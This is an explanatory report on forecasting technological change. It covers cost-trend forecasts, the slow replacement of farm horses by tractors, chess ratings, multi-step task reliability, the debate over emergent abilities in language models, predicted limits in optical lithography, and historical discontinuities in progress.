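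K²(τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The term τ comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which does more damage the further the forecaster extends it. With m = 5, the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year.

The real errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond matched them by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. The table shows results from this version for a technology like solar panels in 2013, with 33 years of data, a K of 0.15 and an average cost fall of 10% a year. Its prediction intervals are ranges that should contain the outcome with 95% probability.

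| Years ahead | Central forecast (share of today's cost) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 23% to 149% |
| 10 | 35% | 8% to 145% |
| 20 | 12% | 1% to 117% |

The cost will very likely fall, but how far is highly uncertain. These ranges also depend on the technology belonging with the 53 that Farmer and Lafond kept. They excluded 13 others, including nuclear power, crude oil and gas-fired power plants, so their results cannot show how likely a new technology's cost is to fall at all.

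Later research extended the method to experience curves and wartime production. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. Trancik and colleagues report that data-driven models predicted better than experts in the first comparisons, but call for tests on more data. They also note that forecasters have underestimated progress in renewables and overestimated it in nuclear power.

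### Working out a crossover date

A cost trend can give a rough date for when a new technology will become cheaper than its rival. If it now costs R times as much, its cost falls by a fraction d each year and the rival's cost stays the same, the number of years to parity is:

T = ln(R) / −ln(1 − d)

A technology that costs eight times as much as its rival reaches parity in about 20 years if its cost falls by 10% a year, and in about 9 years if it falls by 20%. Small errors in the rate can shift the forecast by years, since parity takes 25 years at 8% and 16 years at 12%. The rival's cost may also fall. If it falls by 3% a year while the new technology's falls by 10%, parity takes 28 years instead of 20.

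Farmer and Lafond compared solar panels with an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not improving. They estimated that solar had an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. Making the rival's cost more volatile didn't change that date, but it made it less certain which technology would be cheaper before or after it.

If the rival's cost stays fixed, their formula, applied to the eightfold gap with the table's solar figures, gives the new technology about an 8% chance of being cheaper after 10 years, an even chance after 20 and about a 76% chance after 30. Around 20 years is therefore a reasonable central forecast, but a plan that fails if parity comes ten years late would be risky.

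Past costs can be more informative than early sales for forecasting takeoff. After ten years of falling by 10% a year, the new technology in this example is 65% cheaper but still costs 2.8 times as much as its rival. Sales in the main market may be close to zero, even though the technology is halfway to parity. Takeoff can come before parity or some time after it. Satellite builders bought solar cells decades before the cells could compete on the ground, and a homeowner has to pay for installation as well as panels. A forecaster needs to know the full cost to a particular group of buyers and the cost at which that group will switch.

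### How long the formative phase can last

Successful postwar household durables took off an average of six years after launch. Nemet estimates that solar power took about six decades to become cheap, and he treats the length of that wait as a puzzle. According to an industry pioneer's account in Modern Power Systems' *Photovoltaics come down to earth*, the solar market grew by 25% a year or more throughout its first 30 years, enough to multiply sales about 800 times. Sales had started so low that solar was still a niche product after those 30 years.

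Wright's law may help explain why formative phases differ so much in length. A product that starts at ten times the price its main market will pay needs just over ten doublings of cumulative production if each one lowers the cost by 20%. If cumulative production grows by 25% a year, that takes about 32 years. At 50% a year, it takes about 18. A product that starts at only twice the acceptable price needs about three doublings, which take about ten years at the slower growth rate and just over five at the faster one.

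## How steady improvement produces sudden replacement

A technology can improve at the same modest pace for decades without displacing anything, and then replace its rival within a few years. Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in a December 2025 essay called *Horses*. He wrote that engines improved steadily, yet 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. A farmer choosing between an engine and a team of horses wants whichever does the job better for the money. Improvements to the engine don't change the farmer's choice while it is clearly worse, but once the two are nearly equal, one more small improvement reverses it.

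A sudden switch like this happens only if the competing technology stays the same and all buyers face the same comparison between the two. Neither condition held on American farms, which replaced their horses much more slowly than Jones says.

### Horses and tractors

The number of horses and mules on US farms fell 60% between 1930 and 1950, from 18.9 million to 7.6 million, according to *Horses and Mules*, a table in the US Census Bureau's 1959 Census of Agriculture. From 1920 to 1959, it fell nearly 90%. The decline was close to a straight line, with farms losing 6.3 million animals in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the 1950s. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives percentages that look more like an accelerating collapse: 44% between 1920 and 1940, 46% in the 1940s and 57% in the next eight years. The percentages rose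 mainly because fewer animals were left.

The decline of horses away from farms fits the essay better. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites estimates of 3.45 million of these horses in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a fall of 89% in 15 years, most of it in the last five. They probably did a narrower range of work than farm horses, so motor vehicles needed to be able to do fewer jobs before replacing them.

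Olmstead and Rhode also estimate how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 3.0 million | 72% | 97% |

The ratio of tractor power to animal power rose about fourfold per decade on average, so a logistic curve describes the change reasonably well. Tractors went from supplying a tenth of the combined power to nine-tenths in a little over 30 years.

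Tractors took so long to replace horses partly because a farm has many jobs, and each had its own threshold. The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge machines that could plough but couldn't work between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, was the first general-purpose tractor that could. Rubber tyres, which Allis-Chalmers began fitting to new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Most farms still needed horses for something until the early 1940s, and in 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules. Gross describes the same sequence in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, with tractors spreading quickly in the few jobs that suited them, and more widely once their designs became more general.

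The number of living horses also lagged behind people's decisions, because horses live a long time. It declined slowly until 1960, even though the number of foals collapsed in the early 1920s. Breeders had reacted early. In six important breeding states, registrations of stallions and jacks (the male donkeys that sire mules) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds by the mid-1920s. By then animals made up only about 15 to 30% of the power that farms were adding. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Many of the later survivors did little work. Csorba reports that about two-thirds of the farms using horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

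### Quality, wages and farm size

After inflation, tractors cost about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far more of them in the later period. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, explains the delay with a model in which farmers always choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labour. It doesn't assume that farmers were slow to learn or short of credit. The most profitable mix changed because of tractor quality and wages. Tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, which takes an improvement of only about 2% a year. Real farm wages were flat until 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses took more labour than working with tractors, so higher wages would have favoured tractors even if tractors had not improved.

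Manuelli and Seshadri then reran their model, holding one factor at a time at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, it predicts far too few in every decade, with the largest shortfall after 1940.

Their results also depend on how easily a tractor could replace a horse. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage rise in the use of one thing relative to another when its relative cost falls by 1%. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate it at about 5.5 for tractor power and horse power. At that value, halving the relative cost of tractor power multiplies its use relative to horse power by about 44. If tractors had started with 10% of the work, they would end with 83%, compared with 18% if the elasticity were 1. When the elasticity is set to 1, their model severely underpredicts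 the spread of tractors. Steady improvement therefore produces fast replacement only where the new technology does nearly the same job as the old one.

Farm size mattered less than the cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages. Olmstead and Rhode analysed state data from 1920 to 1959, when the odds of a farm having a tractor rose about 70-fold. On a logarithmic scale, larger farms explain about 8% of that rise, and cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages explain another 22%. The remaining 70% or so covers everything else that changed over time across the country, including better tractors and wider knowledge of them, so the analysis doesn't isolate the contribution of tractor quality. Farm size was also partly a result of adoption. In an Illinois survey from 1916, about a third of the farmers who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average, which moved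 them past the threshold.

Manuelli and Seshadri measured quality more directly, using the prices and specifications of almost every tractor model sold. But they chose some of their economic model's settings to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so the fair test is how well it fits the years in between. Over those years, it follows the number of tractors closely but removes horses too fast after 1940, perhaps because it doesn't account for old horses that farmers keep but rarely work.

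Horses also got cheaper, partly because tractors reduced the demand for them. By 1925 a mature horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after inflation. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this delayed the adoption of tractors in the South, where horses became cheap before suitable tractors arrived. Manuelli and Seshadri find that horse prices made hardly any difference, since buying the animal is a small part of the cost of using it. But Olmstead and Rhode's argument also rests on feed, a much larger part of that cost, which they say tractors made cheaper by raising farm output and lowering crop prices.

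### Chess ratings

Chess is a cleaner case, because the job stays the same and players have a numerical measure of skill. In the Elo rating system, the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is a player's rating minus the opponent's. The expected score is the average number of points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Jones estimates that chess programs gain about 50 rating points a year. The table applies that rate to a program playing a human whose strength never changes.

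| Years from equality | Program's rating lead | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| −10 | −500 | 5% |
| −5 | −250 | 19% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 250 | 81% |
| 10 | 500 | 95% |

The program improves at the same rate throughout, but its score rises by five percentage points in the first decade and 45 in the second. From five years before equality to five years after, its score rises from 19% to 81%. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 760 rating points, or 15 years.

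The Elo formula is again a logistic curve, and the ratio of the program's expected score to its opponent's doubles every 120 points, or about every 2.4 years. A constant rate of improvement against a fixed opponent is enough to produce an S-curve, even without people copying each other or differences among users.

The result of a long match changes faster than the average score. Suppose a program and a human play 101 games with no draws. When the program is 50 rating points behind, it has about a 7% chance of winning more games than it loses. Two years later it is 50 points ahead, and its chance is about 93%. Similarly, a buyer who only wants the better of two options, and can compare them accurately, will give the whole order to the winner even if its lead is narrow.

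IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Six games are too few to measure strength, but that score corresponds to a lead of only 58 Elo points, little more than a year of progress at 50 points a year. The match made headlines because a computer had crossed the threshold of beating the world champion.

Chess programs' ratings support the idea of steady progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* searches the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 for discontinuities, meaning single advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. It finds none worth more than ten years. The largest it notes, in 2008, was worth four years. That jump was partly a change in the test, because the association had moved some programs to faster computers at about the time a much stronger program, Rybka 3, appeared. Since the ratings come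 from games between programs, they are better evidence of how fast programs improved than of exactly when they overtook people.

### Tasks with many steps

A requirement can set a fixed threshold for replacement, as a rival with constant performance does. If a task has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the result, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ.

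| Success per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who tested only 100-step tasks would find a worker with 90% reliability per step useless. At 99% the worker would often fail, and at 99.9% it would usually succeed, though the error rate falls by the same factor of ten from each row to the next. Someone testing ten-step tasks would have noticed the progress much earlier, and someone who needed 1,000 steps would still not have a worker that usually succeeds.

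The longest task a system can complete half the time has a number of steps equal to about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the task. This is one way to understand the time horizons researchers use to measure AI models. The same arithmetic applies to a robot's success rate at each movement in a longer job.

Real tasks often allow corrections. If a worker with 90% reliability notices every failure and can retry the step once, only 1% of steps fail twice. Success on the 100-step task then rises from 0.003% to 37%, even though first attempts are no more reliable. Failures can also cluster in particular steps. If 99 steps are easy and one is beyond the worker, average reliability is 99%, but the task never succeeds. A forecaster therefore needs to know the average reliability, which steps fail, and whether anyone can correct the failures.

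### Emergent abilities in language models

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and larger ones have. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the pattern as performance that stays at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above that level. The examples included multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks. If abilities do appear this way, testing small models gives little warning of what larger ones will do.

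Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an artifact of how researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only for an exactly correct answer. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 60% to 90% as the model grows. Its chance of getting the whole number right then rises from 0.6% to 35%. When Schaeffer's team replaced all-or-nothing scores with smoother measures, such as the probability the model gives each correct part of the answer, many of the jumps disappeared.

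*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula. Let a model's hidden score be z = a log s + b, where s is its scale and a and b are constants, and let the model pass a test only when z exceeds a pass mark. If each tenfold increase in scale adds 10 points and the pass mark is 75, models with hidden scores of 50, 60 and 70 all fail and the next one, at 80, passes. The test results change suddenly even though the hidden score rises by the same amount each time.

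A sudden jump in a model's score can matter in practice even when it comes from the scoring method. For example, a bank can't use an account number with only nine of its ten digits correct. The smooth measure is better for tracking what the model is learning and predicting when it will pass, but the all-or-nothing measure may be closer to what a customer will pay for.

Later work suggests that better scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds smooth, predictable improvement with scale on only 18 of 46 tasks. The other 28 include tasks with sudden breakthroughs, tasks where larger models do worse, and tasks where the results are noisy or show no trend.

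Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly contradicts both camps. Training starts from random settings, and researchers usually train only one large model of each size because of the cost. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times from different starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. The groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring alone had not created them. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Anyone who trained one model per size could easily have seen a failure at one size and a success at the next, and concluded that the ability appeared at the larger size.

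They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after resetting part of it 80 times and training each copy further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some copies of the smaller version scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. Others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The larger version reliably reached about that level or better. Much of this jump therefore came from learning to follow the format, and is little evidence of how much the models knew.

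In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models for the cause of sudden gains in ability. They studied five sizes of the Pythia model family, with ten training runs at each size, using copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence by copying an earlier part of it. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing varied randomly between runs, but larger models made this jump earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

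The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it uses to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns from just after the jump into the version of the model from just before it. This restored most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that learning the patterns caused the jump. However, the tasks were simple and the models were small, with at most 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The results show that abrupt learning can be real, but not how often it explains jumps in the largest models.

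The scoring and training explanations lead to different forecasts. If a pass mark hides smooth progress, a forecaster can extend the trend in the smooth measure to estimate when a model will pass. If each training run either produces the skill or doesn't, a forecaster can at best estimate the probability of success at each model size, which takes several runs.

### Ability, threshold and spread

A forecaster watching for sudden replacement should track the underlying ability, the threshold it has to pass, and how widely that threshold varies between users and jobs. Let A be today's ability, r its gain per year and T the average threshold, all on the same scale. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then:

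years until half have switched = (T − A)/r

years from 10% to 90% switched = 2.56σ/r

If a technology's ability is 40 and rises by 5 a year, and users switch at an average threshold of 100, half of them will have switched in 12 years. The spread of the thresholds, σ, changes the length of the transition but not its midpoint. The move from 10% to 90% of users takes about two and a half years if σ is 5, and about ten years if σ is 20.

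Ability should be tracked with a measure that changes before the outcome does, such as a chess rating, an error rate per step or the cost of ploughing an acre. Market share and pass rates are poor substitutes because they barely change until the threshold is close. The threshold also needs tracking, because it can move too. Cheaper horses and feed raised the threshold for tractors to be worthwhile in the 1920s, and rising wages lowered it in the 1940s.

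Regional figures are one way to estimate the spread. In 1940, 45% of farms in the western Midwest and northern Plains had a tractor, against 4% in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. With differences that large, a nationwide switch within a few years was unlikely. Where the old technology lasts a long time, new purchases give an earlier signal than the stock in use, just as the number of foals gave an earlier signal than the total number of horses.

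A wide spread also gives more warning. In the numerical example with σ at 20, a tenth of users have switched after about seven years, five years before half have. With σ at 5, it takes nearly 11 years for a tenth to switch, and half have switched just over a year later.

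## Limits to performance and the technologies that follow

The forecasts above assume that a technology's ability rises at a steady rate until it passes a threshold. Richard Foster, who applied the S-curve to performance in 1986, argued that progress slows as a technology matures. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) summarise his reasoning in *Choosing Technology*. Early research produces little visible improvement because engineers are still learning by trial and error. Once they know enough, the same effort brings much larger gains. The gains shrink again as the technology nears the limits of physics or of its basic design. One of Foster's examples was the sailing ship. However much designers refine it, its speed is limited by how efficiently sails can turn wind into motion.

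### Effort and time

Foster's curve relates performance to research effort, measured in money or working hours. Many studies plot performance against time instead. The two graphs have the same shape only if effort stays constant from year to year.

Suppose a technology gains 10 points of performance each time the total research done on it doubles, so each gain takes twice as much work as the one before. If growing budgets double the total every two years, performance rises in a straight line, by 5 points a year. If the budget then stops growing, the next ten years add about 20 points instead of 50. On a graph of performance against time, the technology appears to be nearing a limit, although the slowdown comes only from the flat budget.

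*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drives. Christensen found that the S-curve gave companies little help in judging how much a component could improve, because individual components often made dramatic and unexpected gains. He also argued that a company that predicted a limit could cause the slowdown itself by moving its resources to a competing technology.

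Gans and colleagues treat the S-curve as a range of possible outcomes that depends on companies' choices. They compare two electric car companies that both relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built a business around swapping the batteries available in the late 2000s. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and was liquidated in 2013, after investors put in more than $1 billion. Tesla started with an expensive sports car, kept developing its batteries and had a mainstream sedan on sale by 2018. A comparison of two companies can't show that strategy made the difference, and Tesla also benefited from a worldwide fall in battery costs. Still, a curve drawn from Better Place's experience alone would have badly underestimated the technology.

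### Optical lithography

In optical lithography, chipmakers print circuits by coating a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and projecting the image of a patterned mask onto it. Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected data on every development project for the printing machines from 1962 to 1986. Progress looked like an S-curve whether she plotted it against time or against cumulative research effort. Yet experts had been confidently predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977, and the machines kept passing the predicted limits.

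The predictions came from a formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ depends on the optics, the resist and how well the chipmaker controls the process. In the late 1970s the machines used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres (billionths of a metre), NA was 0.167 and k₁ was about 1. Experts thought that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres would be impractical, so they put the resolution limit at about 1,440 nanometres. X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths, which made them the obvious successors.

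A larger lens would also have helped, but it seemed to make focusing too difficult. The depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp, is:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

When k₁ is 1, the ratio of depth of focus to smallest feature size is 0.5/NA. Chipmakers wanted a ratio of three, which limited NA to about 0.167. They later learned to work with a ratio of one, which allowed an NA of 0.5.

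The dominant lithography machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and engineers found it very hard to raise their NA above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses, introduced in 1978, could reach higher values, and Nikon and Canon made several breakthroughs in lens design during the 1980s. Meanwhile, better resists and tighter process control reduced k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in more controlled conditions.

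| | k₁ | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 1.0 | 436 nm | 0.167 | 2,610 nm |
| Limit predicted at the time | 1.0 | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1,440 nm |
| With a larger lens | 1.0 | 240 nm | 0.50 | 480 nm |
| With a larger lens and lower k₁ | 0.5 | 240 nm | 0.50 | 240 nm |
| Later machines | 0.28 | 193 nm | 1.35 | 40 nm |

The machines in the last row have water between the lens and the wafer, which allows an NA above 1. Their smallest feature is 36 times smaller than the limit predicted in the late 1970s. The formula stayed accurate throughout, but experts put values into it that turned out to be wrong.

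Later predictions were little better. When Henderson wrote in 1994, experts put the limit at around 200 nanometres and expected a replacement for optical lithography within three to four years. In the trade press, Griff Resor describes a later roadmap in which optical lithography would last six more years and a different technology would print 100-nanometre features. The industry soon abandoned that schedule.

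The rival technologies had better resolution but serious weaknesses. Fabian Pease reports that researchers used electron beams to make lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960. According to the trade site SemiWiki, however, a fine beam covers a wafer too slowly for mass production. X-ray lithography needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, as its source. It also needed fragile masks the same size as the finished pattern, while optical masks could be five times larger. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1,000 to 1,500 nanometres, but by 1994 they had to reach about 100 to compete. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, eventually took over the finest patterns. It entered volume production around 2019, some four decades after the first predictions.

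One technology's unexpectedly long life doesn't show how often predictions of limits are wrong. Henderson mentions other old technologies that improved when a rival appeared, including iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting, whose progress nearly bankrupted Edison's electric company. But she notes that aerospace engineers used basic physics to predict the limits of the piston engine.

### Smooth curves or irregular steps

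Performance can also stop improving for years without having reached a limit. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance rose in irregular steps separated by long periods of no improvement, rather than along a single S-curve. In later work, they describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve during those years would probably have mistaken the pause for a limit.

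*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model called "step and wait". The model predicts when a technology will next improve and by how much, using the history of that technology and others. For incandescent bulbs, it gives an average step of about 12%, with nearly 20 years between steps. For magnetic storage, the average step is about 42%, with 15 months between steps.

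The researchers backtested several models on the last five years of data for 25 technologies. The technologies came from six markets, including lighting, batteries and computer memory, and had 804 years of data in total. The table shows median errors on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 is an error of about 22% and 0.45 is an error of about 57%. Forecasts in the second column also used information such as the technology's age and the number of competing technologies.

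| Forecasting method | Error from past performance alone | Error with extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz (another S-curve) | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

A forecaster using only past performance would have done better by assuming no change than by fitting an S-curve or an exponential. Many of the technologies didn't improve at first. In the version with extra information, step and wait had a median error of zero in each of the first two test years.

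The test covers only five years, and a forecast of no change would do much worse over 20 years for a technology that keeps improving. Step and wait was the most accurate method, or tied for most accurate, on only 10 of the 25 technologies. The researchers also measured performance by the best product on sale, which makes progress look more abrupt because laboratory work doesn't count until a company sells the result.

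Farmer and Lafond had more success forecasting with steady trends, but only for technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. Falling costs also don't always mean better performance, since a manufacturer can cut its costs every year without releasing a better product.

Irregular progress also makes it hard to tell when one technology has beaten another. LCD monitors first overtook the older cathode-ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996. The tubes regained the lead for a few years, then lost it decisively in 2001. Sood and colleagues argue that their model could have helped Sony, which kept investing in tubes, switch sooner. They made that argument with hindsight, and their forecasting test doesn't cover the years when Sony had to decide.

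### How successive technologies sustain a trend

An industry can keep improving after each of its technologies levels off if another takes over in time. Suppose each generation's ceiling is ten times as high as the last one's, and a new generation reaches its ceiling every ten years. Each generation follows an S-curve, but the best available performance grows by an average of 26% a year. On a logarithmic graph, the sequence stays close to a straight line. If the next generation takes 15 years instead, growth over that period averages about 17% a year, and if no successor arrives, growth stops.

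Computing is the usual example of new technologies taking over as older ones reach their limits. Engineers built computers from electromechanical relays, then vacuum tubes, then transistors. Integrated circuits put many transistors on one chip, so engineers no longer had to wire them together individually. Within lithography, chipmakers made similar but smaller transitions to shorter wavelengths and better lenses. In the mid-2000s, heat stopped chipmakers from raising clock speeds as they had before, so they put several processors on each chip. A graph of clock speed therefore flattens, while a graph of calculations per second keeps rising. Some researchers see a similar succession in AI, with one curve for base language models and a newer one for models trained to reason.

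Under a popular version of Moore's law, computing performance doubles every 18 months. Sood and colleagues found that almost all of the 25 technologies they studied improved considerably more slowly. Even magnetic storage took 28 months to double in their data, although Kryder's law, a well-known rule for hard drives, implies 13. Long exponential growth in computing is therefore weak evidence that another industry will find successor technologies as quickly.

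### The airspeed record

The world airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the record from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, ending at the roughly 3,500 kilometres per hour that the Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, reached in 1976. According to the essay, that record still stands because ramjets had reached their limit and there was too little economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

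Physical limits did affect aircraft design. A propeller loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound, and jet engines avoided that problem. Heat was the main difficulty at the SR-71's top speed. Air brought to a stop against the aircraft reaches more than 400°C, so Lockheed built the plane mostly from titanium.

The X-15, an American rocket plane, had already reached 7,274 kilometres per hour in 1967, about twice the later record of 3,500. It didn't qualify for the same record because a bomber carried it into the air. The record was therefore close to the limit for one kind of aircraft, but engineers already knew how to build much faster ones.

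Demand for anything faster was low. Satellites could do much of the SR-71's work, and the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Concorde, which carried passengers at about 2,200 kilometres per hour, retired in 2003 without a successor. An S-curve fitted to the airspeed record would show a ceiling near 3,500 kilometres per hour, but that ceiling could rise if a government or company decided more speed was worth the cost.

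### Testing a predicted limit

A forecaster can test a predicted limit by listing its assumptions and asking whether each depends on physics, cost or the present design. In the lithography forecasts of the 1970s, the NA of 0.167 reflected the machines of the day and the depth of focus their users wanted, while k₁ reflected manufacturing practice at the time. For closely spaced lines printed in a single exposure, the physical minimum for k₁ is 0.25 and the maximum for NA in air is 1. With 240-nanometre light, those values lower the predicted limit from 1,440 nanometres to 60.

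By the time k₁ had reached 0.28 and NA had reached 1.35, the limit was mostly physical. Even with water under the lens, NA can't exceed about 1.44. Chipmakers then had to print a layer in several exposures or use a shorter wavelength. A forecaster should have taken the same warning much more seriously in this later period than in 1978.

Progress may stop well short of a physical limit if the next improvement costs more than it is worth to buyers. Lithography machines cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and two to three million by 1994, but chipmakers kept buying them because smaller circuits were faster and ran cooler. Airlines had no comparable reason to keep paying for faster aircraft.

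If the limit applies only to the present design, the forecaster should check whether a successor is already improving on every measure that buyers care about. Pease concludes from lithography that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it, but this is too strict as a general rule. LCD monitors replaced cathode-ray tubes without a tenfold lead in resolution, partly because they took up less space.

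The date of a crossover also depends on how the old technology's makers respond to the competition. Suppose a new technology has a quarter of the old one's performance but improves by 40% a year, while the old one improves by 10%. The new technology catches up in just under six years. If the old technology's makers respond by increasing its rate of improvement to 25% a year, catching up takes about 12 years.

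## How often technologies leap ahead, and how often they stall

A forecaster assessing an unproven technology needs base rates for how often similar technologies have leapt ahead and how often they have stalled. The most careful count of leaps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, the research group that found no large jumps in chess ratings. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. Stalls are harder to count because fewer people write histories of technologies that stalled.

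### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress. It takes the gap between the new value and the value the old trend would have reached by then, and divides it by the earlier yearly rate:

size in years = (new value − expected value) / earlier yearly rate

Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year, from 10 twenty years ago to an expected 50 this year, but a new invention takes it to 250. The gap is 200 units, which equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate.

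If the earlier trend is exponential, the same invention is worth only 20 years of progress, because going from 10 to 50 took 20 years and going from 50 to 250 is another fivefold increase. AI Impacts used its own judgment to choose between a straight line and an exponential, and leaned towards the exponential in ambiguous cases, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

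The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, shows how much the size of a leap can depend on the curve used to measure it. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships, it was about 400 years early. But warship size had been growing superexponentially, with a doubling time that kept getting shorter. On a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

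### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities and 53 that caused smaller or less robust ones. (Its summary of the results gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.)

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
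| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
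| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, these jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice as powerful, doubling about once every 500 years. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That was another 11 doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old rate. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.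 Other ways of fitting the trend still give more than 3,000 years.

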